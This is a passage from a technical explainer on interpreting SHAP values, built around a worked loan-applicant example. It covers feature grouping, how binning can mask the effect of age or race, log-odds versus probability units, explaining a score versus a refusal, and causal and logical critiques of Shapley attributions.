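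The right unit also varies with the job. The child-welfare screeners often used age groups based on development, such as infant, toddler and teenager, which they found more natural than groups of equal width. The researchers suggest adding together referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse, because the screeners had too many numbers to look at. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted more detail, and found a patient's pulse over time more useful than its average. Security analysts preferred the original network logs to features calculated from them, because they had to investigate the specific addresses in the logs.

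Trackability matters particularly when a value is a guess. If an applicant leaves the income field blank, the software may fill in an average. The bar for that income looks the same as any other, so the officer needs a note that the applicant didn't supply the figure.

Developers can make some of these changes in the display without changing the model. *Pyreal* (2023) describes software that converts the model's columns back into readable features before showing the explanation, and reports its use in child-welfare screening and wind-turbine monitoring. Zytek and colleagues point out that a model trained only on features that seem meaningful to people may miss real patterns and become less accurate. Changing only the display avoids this risk.

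The evidence that clearer features help comes mostly from what users said. The formal study of the child-welfare tool used artificial data and did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. It showed which features confused them, but a developer could have learned this before building the model by asking a few screeners to read the list.

Images raise the same question, since a single pixel means little to anyone. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses the usual Shapley rule to divide credit among shapes, which it labels with terms such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure". In a study with 43 participants, people chose the shapes as the most interpretable explanation in 60.1% of trials. But they did no better with shapes when guessing what an image showed from the parts an explanation had picked out. They were right 89.7% of the time, compared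 with 91.7% for Grad-CAM, an established method that produces heat maps. MorphoSHAP may also work less well for models that rely on texture, such as fur, because texture has no clear outline.

### Hiding age or race

Someone who chooses how to group features can also use the grouping to hide one. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending because a defendant is black. A developer could put race into a group called "socioeconomic factors", and the chart would no longer show its effect. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore insist on a separate bar for each protected trait, such as age, sex or race.

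A separate bar isn't always enough, as Hwang and colleagues found with 2018 American census data from Virginia. They used boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000, from a dataset of 46,144 people and eight features, and who had public health insurance, from a dataset of 25,524 people and 16 features. They one-hot encoded all the categories.

They first divided ages into bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people in each, and retrained the income model on the binned data. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. A shift of 20 places is impossible with only eight features, so the ranking must have counted the one-hot columns separately.

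The new charts may still be right, because a model given only a person's age group may really rely less on age than one given the exact number. In the more worrying tests, the researchers kept the original model and changed only the data used in the explanation. For one person's explanation, they used twelve bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median for its bin. The contribution of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

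Suppose a model gives borrowers under 25 a risk score of 30% and everyone else 10%. Compared with a 45-year-old, a 22-year-old gets a bar of +20 percentage points for age. Now suppose the bank puts everyone from 18 to 49 into one bin and represents them all by the age of 38. The software then explains the score of a 38-year-old, which is 10%, so the bar for age disappears. The 22-year-old's actual score is still 30% because of their age.

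Hwang and colleagues also used a computer to search for the bin boundaries that made age look least important. The boundaries it found mostly made age look less important than equal-width bins did. The explanations had to remain at least as faithful as those from equal-width bins. An explanation is faithful if its contributions still add up to the right yes-or-no outcome. Between about 89% and 97% of the explanations were faithful, depending on the dataset and the number of bins.

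Race was even easier to hide. When the researchers put White and Black people into one category, and Asian people and everyone else into another, the importance of race in the insurance data fell close to zero. At least 98% of the explanations were still faithful by their measure. They suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own, and that merging White people with another group weakens that signal.

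Researchers had already shown that a company can manipulate SHAP charts by building a deceptive model, altering the data or choosing a biased reference sample. Binning or merging inputs for the same purpose may attract less suspicion, because analysts often do both for legitimate reasons.

However, these tests use a fairly weak measure of faithfulness. If the bank in the simple example refused loans above 35%, an explanation that added up to 10% would count as faithful to a score of 30%, since both lead to approval. An auditor who has the borrower's original score can check more strictly by adding the bars to the reference score and comparing the total with the original. Here the total is 10% instead of 30%, which shows that the chart explains a different record.

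In the audit that Hwang and colleagues describe, the auditor receives only the prepared data and so can't make this comparison. They recommend that audits also cover how the company prepared its data. An auditor with the original records and access to the model can change the 22-year-old's age to 45 and see whether the score falls.

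## In what unit is a contribution measured, and is it the score or the decision that is explained?

The applicant's bars of +16, +10 and +4 are in percentage points because the calculation started from probabilities. If the bank uses a popular kind of boosted-tree model and leaves the SHAP software on its default settings, the loan officer will see these bars instead:

- missed payments: +0.96
- high debt: +0.56
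- new account: +0.27

They come from the same eight scores, the same reference and the same formula, but they are in log-odds and add up to 1.79.

### Log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a 10% risk of default, one borrower defaults for every nine who repay, so the odds are 1/9, or 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

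| Chance of default | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.2 |
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | +2.2 |

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a bar of +0.7 roughly doubles them, whatever they were before. For a borrower at 10% risk, the odds go from 0.11 to 0.22, which is a risk of about 18% (0.22 divided by 1.22), an increase of 8 percentage points. The same bar takes a borrower at 2% to about 4%, an increase of 2 points, and a borrower at 50% to about 67%, an increase of 17 points. An officer comparing two applicants' charts therefore can't tell from the length of the bars whose risk rose more.

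Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, work through a similar case from consumer credit. Two borrowers have risks of 10% and 25%, and a change in one feature multiplies the odds by five. The first borrower's risk rises to about 36% and the second's to 62.5%, so only the second exceeds a 50% threshold. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong, and the paper itself gives the second borrower's increase as 62.5 points, which is the new risk, instead of 37.5.

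Factors that multiply the odds are a little easier to read than log-odds, and the operating-room display for anaesthetists used them. The applicant's three bars correspond to factors of about 2.6, 1.8 and 1.3, which together multiply her odds by six, from 1/9 to 2/3.

### Why the software uses this scale

The outputs of the trees in a boosted-tree model can add up to any number. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a last step converts the total with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. By default, SHAP explains the raw total before that step, according to its documentation for tree models. For yes-or-no predictions from XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosted-tree programs, the raw total is in log-odds, so the SHAP values are too. The random forests in scikit-learn produce probabilities directly, so their SHAP values are in units of probability.

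Two banks could therefore give an applicant the same score but show bars in different units. If the axis is labelled only "SHAP value", the officer has to ask which unit it uses. For a random forest, the software also returns a separate set of values for each outcome. The values for "repays" are those for "defaults" with the signs reversed. If a developer picks the wrong set, the officer will get a chart in which missed payments have a bar of −16.

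There are good reasons to use log-odds as the default. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) argues that probabilities are generally not additive, and so recommends log-odds for methods that explain a prediction as a sum. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that in a logistic regression, which is a plain sum on the log-odds scale, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features. A given amount of debt then gets the same bar for every applicant. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) reports that in naive Bayes, another simple classifier, the model's own log-odds contributions differ from its Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for everybody.

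Log-odds also show differences that are hard to see in probabilities near 0% and 100%. In an example from Delaunay (2026), *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing one of two similar clues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, so the clue can look trivial on a chart in percentage points. However, when Delaunay tested language models that return probabilities instead of text, explaining log-odds rather than probabilities brought no consistent benefit on ordinary text. Explaining log-odds was better for finding planted rules in which either of two clues was enough, but worse when the rule needed both.

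### Converting the bars to percentage points

A loan officer who knows the score as a percentage will want the bars in percentage points too, but converting them one by one gives the wrong total. Starting from 10%, a bar of +0.96 on its own raises the risk by 12.5 points, +0.56 raises it by 6.3 and +0.27 by 2.7. These add up to 21.5 points, whereas the three bars together raise the risk by 30 points, to 40%. Starting from 40% and removing each bar on its own gives drops that add up to about 38 points. The totals differ because the curve gets steeper towards 50%, so a bar adds more points when the other bars are already in place.

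The SHAP documentation says to apply the logistic function to the sum. For the applicant, the sum is −2.20 + 1.79 = −0.41, which converts to a probability of 40%. Applying the function to a single feature's contribution gives a meaningless result. The +0.96 would become 72%, and a feature with no effect would become 50%.

Another method is to scale all the bars by the same factor so that they fill the 30-point gap, which gives +16.0, +9.4 and +4.6. These are close to the applicant's true values in percentage points, but not identical. The probability option in Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* also scales log-odds values to probabilities, and its documentation calls the result approximate. Scaling keeps the order of one person's bars, but the factor differs from person to person, so a ranking averaged over many people can change, as a comparison of charts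 in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows.

The software can also calculate SHAP values for the probability itself if the developer supplies reference data. The bars then have the same unit as the score and add up to the gap the officer can see. But they combine what the model does with the effect of the curve that converts log-odds to probability. For example, a person with both missed payments and debt scores 36%. Adding the two separate effects in percentage points would give 24%, and adding them in log-odds would give about 27%. So about 3 of the 12 points of joint effect come from the curve and the other 9 from the model.

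The new account is the reverse case. It adds exactly 4 percentage points regardless of the order in which features are added, but in log-odds it adds between 0.17 and 0.38, depending on the order. So whether two features interact depends partly on the unit.

Even the sign of a bar can depend on whether it is measured in log-odds or probabilities. Suppose a model has only one feature, and half the reference group has log-odds of −4.2 and the other half −0.2, for an average of −2.2. A borrower with log-odds of −2.2 gets a bar of zero on the log-odds scale. In probabilities, the two halves score about 1.5% and 45%, for an average of 23%, and the borrower scores 10%, so the bar is −13 percentage points.

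Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases from a model with two independent features, one with twice the effect of the other. With a moderate spread in the scores and an average log-odds of zero, switching from log-odds to probabilities changed the sign of a contribution in 6.5% of cases and changed which feature was more important in 3.5%. These differences almost vanished when the scores barely varied, because the curve relating log-odds to probability is nearly straight over a short range. Average importance over all cases can also depend on the unit. In a version where one feature was five times as important as the other in log-odds, it was 6.4 times as important in probabilities.

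Dervovic and colleagues propose changing the model instead, replacing the curve that converts log-odds to probability with a straight line. Each unit of log-odds then changes the score by about 19 percentage points until the score reaches 0% or 100%. In tests on financial data, this reduced accuracy only slightly. But under their formula, anyone with a risk below about 7% in the original model gets a risk of exactly zero, which would not suit a lender whose borrowers are mostly that safe.

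Percentage points are the better choice for a loan officer, even though they take more work to calculate. Log-odds suit a developer who wants to see how the model adds up evidence, or a specialist who works with near-certain scores.

### "38% of the elevated risk"

Some reports convert the bars to percentages, which removes the unit. The applicant's missed payments account for 16 of the 30 points between her and the reference, or 53%. They also account for 16 of the 40 points in her score, or 40%. As shares of the whole score, the three features together make up 75%, and the other 25% is the reference, which the chart doesn't explain. Someone who takes "accounts for" to mean "would disappear without" needs a third figure, 55%, because the score would drop by 22 points without the missed payments.

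Shares are harder to interpret when some bars are negative. Suppose another applicant has bars of +20 for missed payments, +5 for debt and −15 for a long time in the same job. The gap is 10 points, so missed payments account for 200% of it, debt for 50% and the job for −150%. As the gap approaches zero, the shares grow without limit. Dividing by the total length of the bars, 40, gives a tidier 50% for missed payments, but this is no longer a share of the applicant's risk.

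*Cardiovascular disease detection* (Tawfeek, Alrashdi and colleagues, 2025) describes contributions as percentages of a risk score. The researchers showed cardiologists at two Saudi hospitals some of their model's predictions, with SHAP charts. One patient was a 62-year-old with moderate symptoms and a high predicted risk of a major heart attack. A raised level of hs-CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, "accounted for approximately 38% of the elevated risk score", long-standing diabetes for 19% and family history for 18%. The cardiologists found the analysis valuable, particularly the emphasis on hs-CRP.

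The paper describes SHAP values as relative to an average prediction, but it gives neither that average nor the patient's own risk. It also doesn't specify whether the 38% is a share of the excess over the average, the whole score or only the positive contributions. If the average were 10% and the patient's risk 60%, with positive contributions totalling 80 points and negative ones −30, 38% could mean 19, 23 or 30 points. The scale is also unclear, because this type of model initially produces a distance from a dividing line, not a probability. A cardiologist could reasonably conclude that the model gave hs-CRP the most weight for this patient, but could not tell how much risk it added.

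In the loan example, "16 of the 30 percentage points above a typical approved applicant" is a few words longer than "53% of the risk", but it specifies the unit, the total difference and the baseline.

### Explaining the refusal

So far the bars have explained the score. Suppose the bank refuses every applicant with a score of 25% or more. Of the eight combinations of features, only missed payments with high debt (36%) and all three features together (40%) reach that threshold. To explain the decision, the software gives those two combinations a value of 1 and the other six a value of 0, then applies the usual formula.

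Whichever of missed payments and debt comes later in the order changes the decision and gets the whole 1. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. The new account gets 0.

Missed payments had the longest bar for the score partly because they add 10 points on their own, while debt adds 4. That difference doesn't affect the decision, because scores of 20% and 14% both lead to approval. The new account always adds 4 points but never moves a score across the threshold. It comes closest when missed payments are the only other factor, where it raises the score to 24%.

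A lender might instead rank its applicants and lend to a fixed number of them, in which case the explanation should account for the applicant's rank. In the example of the bank with 100 applicants from the discussion of importance weights, 90 applicants have a lower risk score than she does, and none has a lower score than the typical approved applicant. Measured by rank, the new account matters as much as the debt, because either one alone raises a typical applicant's score from 10% to 14%, above the 80 people who score 10%.

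| What the bars explain | M | D | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, in percentage points | 16 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Log-odds | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.79 |
| Rank, in places | 36⅔ | 26⅔ | 26⅔ | 90 |
| Refusal at 25% or more | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Choosing what to explain is separate from choosing the reference group. As Pliatsika puts it, the reference group supplies the values the software tries out, and the quantity explained determines which results count as a success. Comparing the applicant with approved borrowers does not by itself turn an explanation of the score into one of the refusal.

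Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a case in which the most important feature for the score has no effect on the decision. The three features have SHAP values of 6, 6 and 10 for the score. The third raises the score only when one of the other two is present, and either of those is already enough to reach the threshold, so the SHAP values for the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

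Banks may still rank reasons by their contribution to the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The bank refuses when the probability of default passes a threshold, but the procedure ranks the reasons by their Shapley shares of the gap in log-odds between the applicant and an approved profile. If the loan applicant's notice listed three reasons, this ranking would include the new account, even though the account made no difference to the refusal at a 25% threshold.

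Kumar and Chandran recommend matching the explanation to the use, so a bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain that decision. This is sensible up to a point, but one problem with explaining decisions is that the values jump at the threshold. An applicant with missed payments and a new account, but low debt, scores 24%. With a threshold of 25%, all the values are zero, because the bank approves both this applicant and the reference. With a threshold of 24%, missed payments and the new account get 1/2 each.

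The other problem is that the same values can describe different policies. The original applicant's values are 2/3 for missed payments and 1/6 each for debt and the new account, whether the bank refuses scores of at least 24% or at least 15%. Yet if the missed payments turn out to be a clerical error, her score falls to 18%, so she gets the loan under the first policy but not the second.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this with real Lending Club data and a simulated lender that refused anyone above 23%. For one refused borrower, they treated only the loan amount and income as changeable. Each got a SHAP value of 1/2, and changing either one alone would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the borrower had to change both to be approved, but each value was still 1/2.

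An officer who can override the model is usually better off with an explanation of the score than of the yes-or-no decision, because the score distinguishes a narrow refusal at 26% from a clear one at 90%. The officer also needs to see the threshold on the same screen.

### Is the 40% right?

SHAP values in any of these units don't show whether the score is accurate. The bars add up to the gap between 10% and 40% even if 40% is a poor estimate of the applicant's risk.

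A model is well calibrated if about 40% of the people it scores at 40% go on to default. *CredWise* (2026) points out that a model can rank applicants well and still have poorly calibrated probabilities, so the credit-risk system it describes calibrates its probabilities as well as providing SHAP explanations. A common check is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. For a 40% prediction, the squared difference is 0.36 if the borrower defaults and 0.16 if the borrower repays.

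Suppose the bank finds that, at every level of risk, only half as many people default as the model predicts, so it halves all its scores. The applicant's score becomes 20%, the reference becomes 5%, and the bars shrink to +8, +5 and +2. Nothing in the original chart showed that the scores were too high.

SHAP can divide a model's error among the features, as in the example of the swapped operating rooms, but this requires the true outcome. If the bank refuses this applicant the loan, it may never learn whether she would have repaid it.

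The bars don't show how uncertain the score is either. A 40% score based on thousands of similar borrowers looks the same as one based on three. A separate "confidence" figure may not help. In the models that Delaunay audited, it was a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, so it added no information about uncertainty. A count of past cases would be more useful to the officer, such as "198 of the last 500 applicants with scores near 40% defaulted."

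## Do the values show what caused the outcome or what would change it?

A loan officer could take the applicant's bars of +16, +10 and +4 as an answer to any of three questions:

- Why did the model give her a higher score than the typical approved applicant?
- What would lower her score?
- What makes borrowers like her default?

SHAP values are designed to answer the question about the model's score, and the answers to the other two questions can be quite different. The applicant's longest bar is for missed payments, which she can't undo. She can repay debt, and low debt would bring her score to 24%, just under a threshold of 25%. Waiting for her new account to age would bring it only to 36%. The most useful advice is therefore about her debt, which has the second-longest bar. The chart doesn't show that repaying it would be enough, because a SHAP value isn't the amount the score would drop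 if a feature were removed.

Even the 24% holds only for the model, and only if nothing else changes. If she repays over two years, her account will also have aged, and the score will be 20%. If the repayments strain her budget and she misses another bill, a model that counts missed payments may score her higher than before.

A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. Suppose she repays the bank with money borrowed from her brother, a debt no credit bureau records. Her score falls to 24%, but she owes as much as she did before. A better-paid job could make default less likely without changing her score, because this model has no feature for income.

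### Carbohydrates and diabetes

SHAP values can suggest the wrong cause even when the model is accurate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and carbohydrate intake. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. If two patients have the same high reading, the one who ate more carbohydrates is less likely to have diabetes, because the food helps explain the reading. The model correctly predicts a lower risk for that patient, so the high carbohydrate intake gets a negative SHAP value. A patient who took this as dietary advice would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrates lowers the risk of diabetes.

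Sarpong and Commey report that published papers make similar mistakes. Some conclude from SHAP values that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon under study. Others claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. Neither claim follows without strong extra assumptions, and the first requires a separate model of what causes what.

### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

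Kumar and colleagues criticise Shapley values for their mathematics and for how poorly they match what people want from explanations. Their mathematical objections include the dilemma over how to handle unknown features and the equal values that some interacting features receive. They also warn that two fairness audits of the same model can give different figures if a harmless-looking column exactly copies a sensitive feature.

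A bank can address some of this by stating its reference, value function and list of features, but that doesn't settle what the reader wants to use the bars for. Kumar and colleagues take three purposes from earlier work by Selbst and Barocas: respecting the person affected, helping them get a different result, and debating whether the model's rules are justified.

One might try, out of respect, to explain a decision the way people explain things to each other. People usually pick out a few causes and prefer necessary ones. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that temperature is the better explanation, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit among the temperature and both mutations conflicts with this preference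 for necessary causes.

Shapley's rule and Lipton's view conflict only partly. For a beetle that has both mutations and the right temperature, compared with one that has none of the three, Shapley's rule gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which fits Lipton's view. But if the beetle has only one mutation, that mutation and the temperature get 1/2 each, whereas Lipton would still prefer temperature.

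Kumar and colleagues give an example of how SHAP values can mislead people who want a different result. Their model has one feature, x, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². The feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. Because x is above average and its SHAP value is positive, this person may try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible output, and raising x to 2 would lower the output to 1.

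On debating the rules, Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a company's data science team. Managers judged a model useful because some of its highest weights matched their business intuitions. When other weights looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math". By that reasoning, almost any list of weights would have counted in the model's favour.

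Kumar and colleagues conclude that the design of explanation methods should start from specific uses. Their examples show that SHAP values can mislead in each of these uses, but they don't show how often this happens.

### One bar, opposite advice

Suppose a model uses only debt. An applicant who owes $20,000 scores 40%, and the reference is a borrower who owes $5,000. Here are three models that fit this description:

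| Debt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (reference) | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| $19,000 | 38% | 42% | 38% |
| $20,000 (applicant) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| SHAP value for debt | +30 | +30 | 0 |

Debt has the same bar under models A and B, but repaying $1,000 lowers the score by 2 points under A and raises it by 2 points under B. Under model C, repaying $1,000 also lowers the score by 2 points, but debt has no bar. The bar depends on the two ends of the table, while the effect of a small repayment depends on how the model scores debts near $20,000.

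*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, which requires the bars to add up to the whole gap. A linear method gives each feature the value of its own part whenever the model is a sum of one-feature parts. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from the reference to the case.

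The theorem also requires a family of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood around the applicant. Under these conditions, for any bar and any behaviour near the applicant, the family contains a model that has both.

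The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they are not flexible enough. Strictly, it doesn't apply to the boosted trees that many lenders use either, because their output changes in steps. But boosted trees could easily approximate models A and B with small steps, so this exception shouldn't reassure lenders much.

Here, "no better than random guessing" means that no rule for reading the bars, such as "a positive bar means that raising the feature raises the score", can guarantee more than guessing does. Any such rule has a worst success rate among models whose score really rises, and another among models whose score really falls. By the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%. Guessing already reaches that total, since flipping a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%.

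This describes the worst case, and an officer with a particular bank's model may do much better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, and proved that for one family of simple curves, the bar points the wrong way for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. For each case, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. They used the feature's bar to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

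The test of direction was based on a cruder reading of the bars than a careful officer would make, in which a high value means that raising the feature raises the output. This rule fails even for a plain sum, because someone with unusually low debt gets a negative bar for it even though more debt would raise the risk. An officer who knows that the debt is below the reference can allow for that. The crude rule probably explains part of the poor result. It would also help to explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, since no case can be below it. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the bar.

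### Asking the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether low debt would get the applicant under the threshold, the bank needs to run the model once more with low debt entered, which gives the 24% score.

Other questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether small changes in a feature affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values near the case and reports an effect if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. It never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

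1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range of feature values tried, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect at least 92% of real effects. The number grows quickly when several features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that may contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to detect over 90%.

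Asking directly can also correct conclusions drawn from short bars. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers who took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. Model C shows why a zero doesn't prove this. The researchers could have dropped each rule in turn and recalculated the benefit.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests accompanying the SHAP chart with a card about the model. In its example, a doctor interprets the values in ways that seem natural but are correct only for some models, and the card lets the doctor check whether they are correct for this one. A bank could use such a card to tell officers whether a bar's direction reliably shows the effect of a small change.

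### A feature that cannot change the result

Another critique uses definitions from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the result, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no unnecessary members. When the bank refuses applicants with scores of 25% or more, missed payments and high debt are together sufficient for the applicant's refusal, and the new account is irrelevant.

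Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that an irrelevant feature can even have the longest bar. Their example is a function with four yes-or-no inputs, which can be restated as a loan office's rule. A model flags an application for review if it arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. A customer applies online with all three documents and isn't flagged. Nobody who provides all three documents is flagged, so it's irrelevant that this customer applied online and not at a branch.

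To calculate the SHAP values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat every combination of unknown inputs as equally likely. The table shows the average chance of a flag as the customer's documents become known.

| Documents known to be present | Flag, channel unknown | Flag, known to be online | Online adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 18.75 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

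Across all orderings of the four features, the channel is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three documents, so its SHAP value is the average of the last column, +17.2 percentage points. The four bars must add up to −18.75 points, the gap between the average of 18.75% and the customer's 0%. The three documents share the remaining −35.9 points equally, at about −12.0 each. The channel has the longest bar, although it is the only feature that couldn't have made any difference to this customer.

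Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs whose output isn't constant. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a longer SHAP bar than a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. But only about 10% of all cases had this problem, and an irrelevant feature had the longest bar in about 0.16%. The problem can be much more common in particular models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, built models from six small public datasets with yes-or-no features, and the share of cases with the problem ranged from 3% to 59%.

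These results also depend on treating all combinations as equally likely, so half of all customers leave out any given document. If each document were missing only 5% of the time and 80% of customers applied online, each document's bar would be −4.1 points. The channel's bar would shrink to +1.4 points and be the shortest, but it would still appear even though the channel is irrelevant.

### Is relevance the right test?

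In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that an irrelevant feature, meaning one with no role in any minimal explanation, should get no importance. This is their answer to the objection that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. They also prove that anyone who wants to change a result by changing as few features as possible never needs to change an irrelevant one.

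That is a good answer for a customer who wants a different result, but it is less convincing for someone who asks why this customer's result differs from the average. Online applications are flagged more often than others, so the channel can reasonably raise the expected chance of a flag while the documents lower it. The harm comes when an officer reads the +17.2 as a reason for this customer's result.

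Relevance also doesn't distinguish a feature that nearly changed the decision from one that never could. Like SHAP values for the refusal, it can change abruptly when the bank moves its threshold. If the threshold were 24% instead of 25%, the loan applicant's new account would become relevant.

Later work keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces the problem to the use of averages and describes "corrected SHAP scores" based on sufficiency. A set of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 if it doesn't. In the document example, each document gets 1/3 and the channel gets 0. For the loan applicant's refusal at 25%, missed payments and debt get 1/2 each and the new account gets 0. These are the same values as when the bars explain the refusal instead of the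 score.

Létoffé and colleagues also show that averages can mislead when the output is a number. In their example, the output is 1 whenever the first of two features is present. When the first is absent, the output is 1.5 if the second is present and −0.5 if it isn't. If both are present, the output can change only if the first is removed. Yet the first gets a SHAP value of 0 and the second gets +0.25. The first gets 0 because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be considered, and knowing the first feature raises the average output when it is considered before the second but lowers it by the same amount when it is considered after.

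*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds that value functions suitable for correcting the scores are at least as hard to compute as the usual one, and proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of the desired properties. Corrected scores still don't show how far the applicant is from the threshold.

### "If your debt had been low"

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues formalised this approach in 2017, and Ustun and colleagues later restricted the search to changes a person can make. Kumar and colleagues contrast SHAP values with both approaches.

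At a threshold of 25%, the applicant would be accepted if she had either no missed payments, which would lower her score to 18%, or low debt, which would lower it to 24%. A program that searched for the largest improvement would select having no missed payments, but she can't change her payment history. If the bank excluded past events from the search, the program would select low debt, which she can act on.

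Someone has to decide which features can change, and by how much. The search usually treats each change as separate from the rest of the person's life. It also assumes that the bank will still use the same model and threshold when she returns. If the bank has lowered its threshold to 22% by then, low debt alone will no longer be enough, and she will also need an older account. When a suggested change would meet the threshold with only one point to spare, the explanation should warn her that the model or threshold may change.

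Counterfactuals also leave out information a loan officer may want. "Low debt would have led to approval" doesn't show that missed payments contributed most to the applicant's score. And since the advice is about the score, she could follow it by moving debt to a lender that doesn't report to credit bureaus, which would improve her score without making her more likely to repay.

### When debt leads to missed payments

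Causal Shapley values take into account how the features affect one another. Suppose that high debt always makes people like the applicant miss payments. Setting debt to her value then also gives the reference borrower missed payments, so the score rises from 10% to 36% instead of 14%. Setting missed payments to her value doesn't change anyone's debt. The usual formula now gives these bars:

| Method | M | D | N |
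|---|---|---|---|
| Original SHAP values | +16 | +10 | +4 |
| Causal Shapley values | +5 | +21 | +4 |

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how to divide such a bar into direct and indirect effects. Of the 21 points for debt, 10 are direct and 11 come through missed payments. The direct part equals debt's original bar because SHAP values that ignore the links between features include only direct effects.

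The causal bars may better explain how she came to have a high score, but they don't show what she can do now. Repaying the debt today would lower her score only to 24%, because it wouldn't erase the payments the debt made her miss. If her debt had been low all along, she would have missed no payments and her score would be 14%.

The conditional value function also links the features, but it doesn't account for the direction of cause and effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of age and education. Learning that someone has a degree changes one's estimate of their age, but giving someone a degree doesn't make them older. Causal methods avoid this mistake if somebody knows which way the effects run. That paper's method needs a model of how each feature depends on the others. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to learn the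 causal links from the data, so the bank doesn't have to supply them, but the bars then depend on whether the software has found the right links.

Even with the right causal links, the values depend on how the credit is divided. Counting only the orders in which debt comes before missed payments, while filling in the typical applicant's values, gave +22 for missed payments and +4 for debt. This reverses the causal ranking, even though both calculations assume that debt came first. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a chain in which one feature determines a second, which alone determines the outcome. Causal Shapley values give the two features equal credit, so a reader can't tell from them which feature started the chain.

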